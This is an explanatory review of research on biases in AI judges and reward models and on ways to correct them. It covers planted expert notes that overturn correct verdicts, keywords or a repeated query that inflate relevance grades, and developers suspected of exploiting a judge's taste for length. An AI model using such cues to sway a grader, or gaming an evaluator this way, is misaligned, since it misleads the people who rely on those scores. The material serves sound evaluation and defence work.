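AI systems often work in groups, and a judge that grades the final answer may also see the discussion that led to it. If wrong advice makes the answer worse and also changes how the judge reads it, the score mixes two effects. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated them by having judges rate the same revised answer "blind", without the discussion, and "informed", with it:

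apparent change = (blind rating of revised answer − blind rating of first answer) + (informed rating of revised answer − blind rating of revised answer)

The first bracket is the change in the answer, and the second is the judge's reaction to the discussion. Suppose a first answer scores 4 out of 5, and the answer revised after bad advice scores 2 when the judge can't see the discussion and 3 when it can. Comparing only the 4 and the 3 would show a one-point drop, although the answer itself got two points worse.

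In the experiment, four small models answered 1,500 questions, read six invented peer opinions and answered again. On TruthfulQA, a classifier estimated how strongly each new answer supported a particular wrong claim. Average support was 14.2% without peers, 9.0% when all six peers were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong, so wrong peers raised support for the claim more than correct peers lowered it.

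Six judges then rated the answers, and changing the judge could reverse the apparent effect of the discussion. For each judge, Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient that is positive if seeing the discussion raises ratings when the peers are right and lowers them when the peers are wrong. On TruthfulQA, the coefficient was positive for Mistral 7B, close to zero for Qwen 2.5 7B, and negative for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini.

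A negative coefficient may reflect good judgment, since correct peers may help a judge spot an error in the answer, as a reference solution would, and so rightly lower its rating. The coefficient doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the peers, so it doesn't show whether the lower ratings came from good or poor judgment. The judges did have room to improve, because without the answer key they gave known correct answers an average of 3.91 and known wrong ones 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they had the key.

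### A reviewer's note against the judge's own checks

A mistaken opinion can sway AI judges even when they can gather their own evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict, then added a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite one. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks.

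In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it again confirmed all 200 but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. Another AI model classified the reversals. It found that in 67% to 75% of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

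The assertion in the note mattered more than the mention of a reviewer. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error an agent had made. A note that named a reviewer but asserted nothing had about as much effect as unrelated text of the same length. Telling the judge that an error was present had far more effect than asking it to check for that error. Notes also had more effect when they used "definitely" rather than "might", and when they were attributed to a domain expert rather than an earlier AI judge. On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did.

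Brown and colleagues found that the Claude judges gave in more often when they investigated for longer. The researchers take this to mean that extra checking doesn't protect against giving in, but harder cases probably take longer to investigate and also leave the judges less certain. The two open-weight judges gave in less often when they took more steps.

### Earlier scores

Psychologists call it "anchoring" when a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in eight judges that scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also said that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

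Adding this information clearly lowered the average scores of seven judges. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

It's less clear that this was anchoring. GPT-4.1 usually gave one piece of creative writing a 5 without the extra information. When it saw an earlier score, its own score was almost certain to begin with a 4, whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, its score did rise with the earlier score, by 0.27 for each point. Every earlier score was also a failing one, so the judges may have reacted to the news that a previous version had failed. Testing high earlier scores, and an irrelevant number in the same place, would help separate these explanations.

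### When an earlier score is evidence

A grader that wants the best possible estimate should sometimes use another grader's score:

combined estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × earlier score

If the two graders are equally accurate and make independent errors, w, the weight the judge gives its own score, should be 0.5. A judge that would give 4.2 on its own should then give 3.6 after seeing an earlier score of 3.0. If the earlier score is random, w should be 1 and the judge should stay at 4.2. This assumes both scores are for the same text. A score for a previous draft is only indirect evidence about the revision, since the writer may have fixed the problem.

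If the operator wants a second opinion, the second grader shouldn't see the earlier score, even an accurate one, because the operator may then count it twice, as with an author label. For example, if the first grader gives 3.0 and seeing that score moves the second grader from 4.2 to 3.6, a plain average of the two scores is 3.3, which gives the first grader's opinion three quarters of the weight.

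In Kapetanovic and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4.1 re-examined 441 business messages that an older classifier had sorted into three categories. On the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, showing GPT-4.1 the old label cut its accuracy from 21.6% to 11.3%. On the other 219, the researchers substituted a wrong label, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It is hard to conclude from these results that GPT-4.1 was wrong to defer. Without any label, it was right on about 215 of the 441 messages, compared with the classifier's 219, and a label from an equally accurate classifier deserves some weight. Because GPT-4.1 was shown only wrong labels, the experiment measured the harm from deferring but not the benefit.

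*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding another answer and its score to the prompt so that the judge uses the scale more consistently. The example shows the judge what an answer with that score looks like without offering an opinion on the answer it has to grade. The example should still be chosen carefully, because *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies the score attached to a reference answer as a source of bias.

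### Text that adds length or keywords

Yu and colleagues also had their models grade single passages from 0 (not relevant to the query) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They took passages that both people and the judge had graded as not relevant, and put one of three sentences at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", these were:

- an answer that avoided the query's words, saying that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives
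- a sentence that used the words "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of grouped words
- the query itself

The first sentence answers the question, so it should raise the grade, and most models raised it to 1 or 2. The other two, a list of words and a repeat of the query, give the searcher no information. But the list raised Gemma 3 4B's grades about as much as a real answer did, and the repeated query led it to give most of the passages the top grade. The list had little effect on Qwen 3 8B's grades, and the repeated query had fairly little effect on the grades from Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

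The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen passages, and kept the versions that Gemini judged to have the same meaning. All four models gave the shortened passages lower grades. Some of these lower grades may be justified, because shortening a passage may remove details that matter to the query, and Gemini both wrote and checked the versions.

Zhao and colleagues added twelve kinds of cue to the prompts of code judges, including the note about a refined revision. Several of the other cues also drew verdicts towards the candidate they favored. Distracting material had the largest effect on a GPT-based judge, cutting its accuracy on automatically written software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

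### Irrelevant text in medical judgments

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, compared irrelevant text with relevant text of the same length. Their task was to decide whether a patient's record contained enough information for a medical decision. One example uses a stroke-risk score that gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and 2 points for a previous stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so no missing fact can change the result. In general, with some facts missing, a case is settled if

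lowest possible total ≥ threshold, or highest possible total < threshold

Models saw one settled and one unsettled case and had to pick the settled one. The researchers then added a sentence to one case without changing which was settled. It gave either another fact used in the score or an irrelevant detail, such as a drug allergy. They measured

attraction = error rate with the sentence in the unsettled case − error rate with it in the settled case

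The table gives attraction in percentage points. A positive result means the sentence drew the model towards the case that contained it. "Reasoning" means the highest setting tested.

| Model | Irrelevant, no reasoning | Irrelevant, reasoning | Relevant, no reasoning | Relevant, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −20.8 | 0.0 | +29.2 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −16.7 | −0.8 | +16.7 | +19.2 |
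| Qwen3.5-27B | −35.8 | −10.0 | +26.7 | +19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −34.2 | +2.5 | +8.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −19.2 | −4.2 | +14.2 | +18.3 |

Without reasoning, an irrelevant sentence averaging eight tokens made every model less likely to call a case settled. Reasoning removed most of this effect, though some remained for Opus when the irrelevant text doubled or quadrupled the length of the case. Reasoning helped much less with relevant facts that left the case unsettled, which influenced four of the five models almost as much as they did without reasoning, or more. Reasoning may help a model dismiss an irrelevant detail, such as a drug allergy, but not recognize that another useful fact still leaves the question open. The models were judging whether they had enough information, so these results may not apply to grading answers.

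### Is any of this dilution?

None of these experiments shows dilution in the psychologists' sense, in which irrelevant details pull judgments towards the middle. On a scale with midpoint m, dilution and a uniform shift predict different scores:

dilution: new score = m + k × (old score − m), with k between 0 and 1

uniform shift: new score = old score + c

On a scale from 1 to 5, dilution with k = 0.75 would lower a strong answer's score from 4.6 to 4.2 and raise a weak one's from 1.4 to 1.8. A uniform upward shift of 0.3 would raise both scores.

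The medical results look more like a uniform shift, in which irrelevant text makes any case seem less settled. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34% to 48% when the text was in the settled case and fell to 27% when it was in the unsettled one. If the text had weakened the impression that each case made, the unsettled case would have seemed more settled, and errors would have risen there too.

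Yu and colleagues' results for lengthened passages look more like dilution, because lengthening raised low grades and sometimes lowered high ones. But the researchers chose the passages by the judge's own earlier grades, and a noisy judge's extreme grades tend to move towards the middle on a second grading even if the text hasn't changed. The longer versions were also meant to preserve the passage's meaning, so they didn't test the effect of irrelevant details. A proper test would group answers by human ratings, add the same irrelevant sentences to good and bad ones, and compare the resulting grades with those for a plain paraphrase.

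### The judge's own opinion of a claim

A judge's own beliefs can also affect its grades. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" got 6, although neither gives any evidence. People gave both sentences 1. In the published results for harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. Telling models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with the claim didn't remove the gap.

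True claims may get higher ratings because they really are more persuasive. To separate belief from truth, the researchers invented a person, Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts, and trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These changes were much larger than the average shift of about 1 to 2 points, but the results show that learned beliefs alone can change the ratings.

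Whether this counts as a bias depends on the task. A fact-checker should score a true claim above a false one, but a debate judge should assess how well each side argues. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure on a harmful claim, Gemma 2 9B scored the side arguing for the truth 2.2 points higher, and OLMo 3 7B scored it 0.4 points higher. Asking for explicit reasoning raised OLMo's gap to 2.9 points. Reasoning had reduced the effect of irrelevant text in the medical study, but here it gave the model more opportunity to use its own judgment of the claim.

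### The wording of rubrics

The wording of a rubric may influence a grader's verdict beyond telling it what to look for. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the answer. It did better than chance on rubrics for medical conversations and for research questions. That isn't necessarily a bias, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. More answers will fail a criterion that asks for a rare drug's exact dose than one that asks for a polite reply.

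The researchers therefore also tested reversed answers and reversed criteria. They had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, and the judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for another. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, and some may have been faulty. The results also come from a single judge model from 2024. If they are roughly right, this judge often kept its verdict when it should have changed it, which is a different problem from responding to a particular choice of words.

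*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests wording more directly and reports that judges' scores can change with the order of the rubric and the labels for the scores, neither of which has anything to do with the answer.

### Pairwise and pointwise grading

The order of answers matters only when a judge sees several at once. Other people's opinions affect both pointwise grading, where a judge scores one answer at a time, and pairwise grading, where it compares two. Guerra and colleagues found this effect in pointwise grading, and in JudgeBiasBench, claims about what most people prefer overturned pairwise verdicts. Inserted text also affects both, but the evidence comes from different tasks, with keywords in pointwise grading of passages and distracting material in pairwise grading of code. The judge's own beliefs changed scores for single arguments and for opposing debaters. The evidence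 on earlier scores and rubric wording comes from judges that graded one item at a time.

Yu and colleagues tested four models on the same collections of passages with both pointwise (yes-or-no) and pairwise grading. In pointwise grading, passages that the model accepted but people had rejected made up 19% to 45% of the total. In pairwise grading, the models preferred the worse passage in both orders in only 4% to 10% of pairs, but their verdict depended on the order in at least 24%. Switching to pairwise grading would therefore have replaced many inflated scores with contradictory verdicts.

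## Correcting scores and procedures without changing the grader

An operator who can't retrain a grader can adjust its scores afterwards or change its inputs and instructions. Statistical adjustment works best for averages over many answers, such as leaderboard scores, while a better procedure can also improve individual verdicts.

### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed opponent. Its designers randomized the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. On the public leaderboard, however, extra words could raise a model's score a great deal. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's.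 They fitted this equation to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + b × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the differences) + request term

The model term is the general difference in strength between the model and the opponent. The request term allows for the opponent handling some requests better than others. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the opponent's, extra words have little further effect. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length difference to zero, calculate the chance of winning on each request from the other two terms, and average the results.

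The method was tested on models asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows their win rates before and after length control. GPT-4 Turbo is both one of the tested models and the opponent, so its ordinary answers score 50% by definition.

| Model | Concise | Concise, controlled | Ordinary | Ordinary, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
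| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Length control removed almost all of the score gap between Mixtral's concise and detailed answers. For Claude 2.1, the gap shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since concise answers can leave out something useful.

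The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers just over half as long as the opponent's, and length control moved it up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose five places. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

The new ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's human votes better. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain an increase of that size (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet adjust its own scores for length. The better match suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than people did, but not that length should be ignored.

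The method is less reliable when a model's short answers are also its bad ones. The regression could then attribute the losses to shortness, and setting the length difference to zero would remove them from the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping b slightly closer to zero than the best fit, so that the model term accounts for such losses first.

### Style control in Arena

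Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adjusts human votes in much the same way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original version of the post by Li and colleagues, adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + b₁ × length + b₂ × lists + b₃ × headers + b₄ × bold type

Each style term starts as the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, such as token count, divided by the sum of those values. The result is then put on a common scale. Before scaling, an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives (40 − 20) / 60, or 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02.

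Suppose model A's strength is 0.2 higher than model B's, the length coefficient is 0.8, and A's answers are longer by 0.5 on the common scale. The log-odds are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which gives A a predicted 65% of votes. With the length difference set to zero, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and A's predicted share falls to 55%, so length accounts for two thirds of A's lead over an even split.

In Arena's data the length coefficient was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold type (0.019). But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the list term had picked up some of the effect of length. The choice of terms also affects the ranking, in which several models can share a place:

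| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models had shared sixth place, and after the full adjustment their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth. On Arena's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

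### Sentiment control and Arena's current practice

Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds terms for the number of emojis and for tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorts each conversation's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these terms included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Without adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to mock them. If so, adjusting for tone would take away credit that the insulting answers earned by following the request.

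In late October 2026, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page listed style control as the default view of the text leaderboard. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena stopped using it for the search leaderboard in August 2025 and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there.

In May 2026 Arena added terms for two effects unrelated to style. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into contests, in which a user who had been talking to one model received answers from two randomly chosen ones. These users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers. An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, so the case for removing the position effect is strong. The case for removing the company effect is less clear, because a related model may continue the conversation more smoothly.

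### Length-adjusted HealthBench scores

HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-graded medical benchmark, can reward length even if the grader marks every criterion correctly, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria that earn points. Since OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company has reported scores adjusted for length:

adjusted score = score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

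The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged, raises the scores of shorter answers and lowers those of longer ones. The penalty per 500 characters is 1.47 points out of 100 for HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians, 2.99 for the original benchmark, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same penalties. Astra's answers on the original benchmark averaged 1,760 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 56.9 to 58.3. Its answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, and its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

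The adjustment can move a model from first place to last. Of five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score on the original benchmark (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9), because its answers were long, averaging 4,222 characters.

Other developers now use the formula. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports the adjusted Professional score. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives adjusted scores on HealthBench Hard of 25.25 for KMed-31B and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, so the unadjusted scores must have been about 42 and 39. The adjustment therefore turned KMed-31B's lead of roughly 3 points into a deficit of 16.

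The penalty for adding a single fact is mild. On the Professional version, a 100-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.3 points, while meeting a criterion worth a tenth of the rubric raises it by 10 points. A model therefore still gains by adding a fact that meets a criterion and loses by adding filler.

The size of the penalty is harder to justify. OpenAI estimated it by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line. The longer answers presumably contained more useful information as well as more padding, so the line measures the total effect of a longer answer rather than the effect of length with content fixed. The line may also fit other companies' models badly if their extra words are more or less useful than those of OpenAI's models.

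### When length stands in for quality

All these adjustments can remove credit an answer deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If the regression doesn't measure the quality of those steps, it will count their value as an effect of length.

In the example with a 65% win rate, length contributed 0.4 to the log-odds. If half of that came from useful explanation, model A's log-odds should be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a win rate of 60% rather than the adjusted 55%. More votes of the same kind can't establish the right split, so LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials. An operator could also add padding to a sample of answers, measure how much the padding alone changes the verdicts, and use that figure as the length coefficient.

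*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* applies a similar correction to the scores of reward models, without retraining them. In its simplest form,

corrected score = score − average score of answers of similar length

A more general version uses locally weighted regression to fit a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. Across 33 reward models, this correction raised results on the RewardBench test by an average of 3.11 points. Unlike a fixed penalty, it can also help a reward model that penalizes long answers, because subtracting their lower average raises them relative to short ones. But it leaves long and short answers with about the same average score, which is right only if they are equally good on average.

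### Nine strategies compared

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, using five judges between April and June 2025. The first was a plain prompt asking for a verdict with reasons. The others were:

- *Order swap*: the judge sees both orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts conflict.
- *Repeated runs*: the same judge votes three times at different temperatures.
- *Mixed panel*: judges from different companies vote.
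- *Rubric*: the judge scores each answer on five criteria before giving its verdict.
- *Reasoning first*: the judge analyzes the answers step by step before giving its verdict.
- *Reference answer*: the judge also sees a model solution.
- *Combined prompt*: the judge reasons and fills in the rubric in one response, and does so in both orders.
- *Full combination*: a larger bundle of the same measures.

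The table shows how often the verdicts matched human verdicts under five of the nine. MT-Bench supplied 400 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers. LLMBar supplied 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has appealing but irrelevant features.

| Judge | Plain | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
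| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| **LLMBar** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
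| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined prompt worked best for three judges on MT-Bench and made no clear difference to the other two. After correcting for testing 20 combinations of judge and strategy, only its gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained statistically significant in both of Soumik's analyses. On LLMBar, Llama did 13 points worse with the same prompt. The reasoning-first strategy was safer there, with a large gain for Claude and no loss for any judge.

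Swapping the order helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other mainly because of ties. People declared ties on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but four of the five judges did so on only 3% to 4% with the plain prompt. Turning conflicting verdicts into ties brought those four closer to the human rate. On LLMBar, a tie is never correct. If a judge contradicts itself on 20% of LLMBar pairs, a single run should get about half of them right, so calling them all ties lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points. On a leaderboard, the operator can avoid this loss by counting each conflict as half a win for each model.

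The rubric had little effect on MT-Bench, but this was a weak test of rubrics because the judge could give one answer higher marks and still choose the other. A true rubric grader must choose the answer with the higher total.

Gemini Flash with the combined prompt reached 71.0% and Claude 69.5%. Soumik concludes that a cheap judge can outperform an expensive one, but with 400 pairs each figure could be off by about 5 points, so the two are better described as equal. Flash costs about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015.

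Closer agreement with people did not always mean less bias. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. The combined prompt raised Claude's to +0.73 and moved four of the five judges towards padded answers.

### Warnings and self-critique

Yin and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. One was a warning in the prompt that named and described the bias. The other was self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, examines it for signs of the bias and decides again. For comparison, they also tested critiques written by RBD-8B, a small model trained to detect biased verdicts.

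The table averages their results over the three judges. For order, it gives the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders. For the other cues, it gives accuracy on pairs where the cue favored the wrong answer.

| Cue | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Order | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |
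| Majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Positive tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Invented references | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Assertive wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Self-critique beat the plain prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue, all except the order cue with gpt-oss-120b. The warning helped in 13 combinations and slightly worsened results in seven, including the formatting cue for all three judges.

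The warning clearly worked better than self-critique only for invented references. With the plain prompt, Claude was wrong on 106 questions with this cue. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-critique only 28. In its critique, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A warning can lead the judge to discount the citation before it has a verdict to defend.

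The external critic did worse than the plain prompt in five of nine cases involving references, assertiveness and formatting. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the critic's training, which did not cover those cues. That can't be the whole explanation, because the training did cover order, and the critic still made all three judges less consistent on order, with Gemma's consistency falling from 83.7% to 60.4%.

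An operator often doesn't know which bias to name. When Claude looked only for "any systematic bias", self-critique worked about as well for order and tone as when the critique named the bias. For length, though, accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the critique named length. Listing all seven biases without saying which applied raised accuracy for length to 97.8%, so a list is a sensible default.

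Because the cues in these tests favored the wrong answer, a judge could also have improved its score by distrusting every citation, including real ones. Before relying on a warning, an operator should therefore also test it on pairs where the better answer has the cue. Self-critique takes more computation than a warning because it needs further calls to the model for every verdict, while a warning only adds a sentence to the prompt.

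### Matching the remedy to the cue

The table gives a reasonable first choice for each kind of cue.

| Cue | First remedy to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Author labels, earlier scores, others' opinions | Delete them before grading | Clues in the answer itself remain |
| Order of answers | Grade both orders and split conflicting verdicts | Twice as many calls |
| Length, in a ranking | Add a length term to the regression | Can remove credit for useful detail |
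| Length, in a single verdict | Self-critique that names length | Extra calls |
| Formatting | Put both answers in the same layout | Can remove layout that helps readers |
| References | Warn the judge, and check the sources | The judge may distrust real references |
| Emotional or assertive wording | Self-critique | Extra calls |
| The judge's own outputs | Use judges from other model families | Judges can share preferences |

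Deleting a label is easy, and the grader can't respond to a label it never sees. Arena takes a similar precaution with human voters by discarding conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. These account for less than 4% of votes. Hiding names does little against self-preference, however, because the judge's own answers are still written in its style. When a reviewer's note contains evidence, such as an input that makes a program crash, the operator can pass on the evidence and delete the reviewer's verdict.

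Soumik recommends giving answers the same formatting before grading, but did not test how well this works. The benefit probably depends on the subject. With the plain prompt, Claude chose the Markdown version in all 20 math comparisons but showed no preference in the 20 creative writing comparisons. Tables and code blocks also help readers most in technical answers, so a common layout that keeps them is safer than plain text.

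Giving a judge reference answers reduces errors of judgment more directly than it reduces bias. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, an answer key helped the judges tell correct answers from wrong ones. A judge that can compare a response with the right answer has less need to rely on a confident tone or a citation. But on open-ended tasks, a single reference may lead the judge to mark down good answers that take another approach.

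A mixed panel helps only when its members have different biases. Soumik cites *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) as evidence that diverse panels are more reliable, but also cites *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma et al., 2025), which found that more perspectives can amplify some biases. Gemini Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o favored Markdown by 0.76, 0.68 and 0.10, so a panel that averaged their scores would still favor it by 0.51.

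A panel of judges works better against self-preference, because each judge favors a different model. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other seven judges did. If all eight judges count equally, that bias raises Sol's average rank by only 0.37 places. Excluding Sol as a judge of its own answers removes the bias entirely.

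## Retraining graders and editing their internal representations

Developers who can retrain a grader, or access its internal activations, can try to remove a bias from the grader itself. Some change the data it learns from, some train it to separate quality from other features, and some edit the model after training.

### Training on pairs that isolate quality

Pairs of answers written for the purpose can break the link between quality and the cues that accompany it in preference data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that does this without a list of the cues to be removed. It has four steps:

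1. A language model lists the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The reward model must learn to score the better version higher.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

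The ties are meant to stop the reward model from favoring answers for irrelevant features such as length. Suppose one answer about photosynthesis is long and clear, and another is short and muddled. Both are useless as answers to a question about income tax. Labeling them a tie sets the target probability at 50%, which means equal scores under the Bradley-Terry formula, so favoring the long one doesn't reduce the training loss. The ties also compensate for the fact that a clearer rewrite is often longer, so training on rewrites alone could teach the model to prefer length.

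Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% (their introduction also gives 4.5%), with the largest gains in safety and reasoning. It also did better on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model handles rewording that preserves an answer's meaning. However, a reward model could fit the ties by detecting that both answers are off topic, and still reward length in on-topic answers. The method also depends on the list of qualities. If the language model lists thoroughness, the rewrites will train the reward model to favor detail.

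### Training on answers that carry the cue

Zhou and colleagues took the opposite approach and specified the cues. For pairs in a general preference dataset, they had GPT-4o write extra bad answers, each with a subtle error and a strong form of one of the cues in JudgeBiasBench, such as an invented citation. For two cues, answer order and other people's opinions, they changed the prompt instead. In a check of 100 of the GPT-4o answers, 87 had the intended cue and 96 were still worse than the good answer.

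A judge trained on this data first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per cue. During reinforcement learning, it then writes several verdicts on each pair. Each verdict earns 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong, minus half a point if the format is wrong.

A reward model learns by contrastive learning, which compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once:

loss = −log [ e^(g/τ) / (e^(g/τ) + e^(b/τ) + sum of e^(c/τ)) ]

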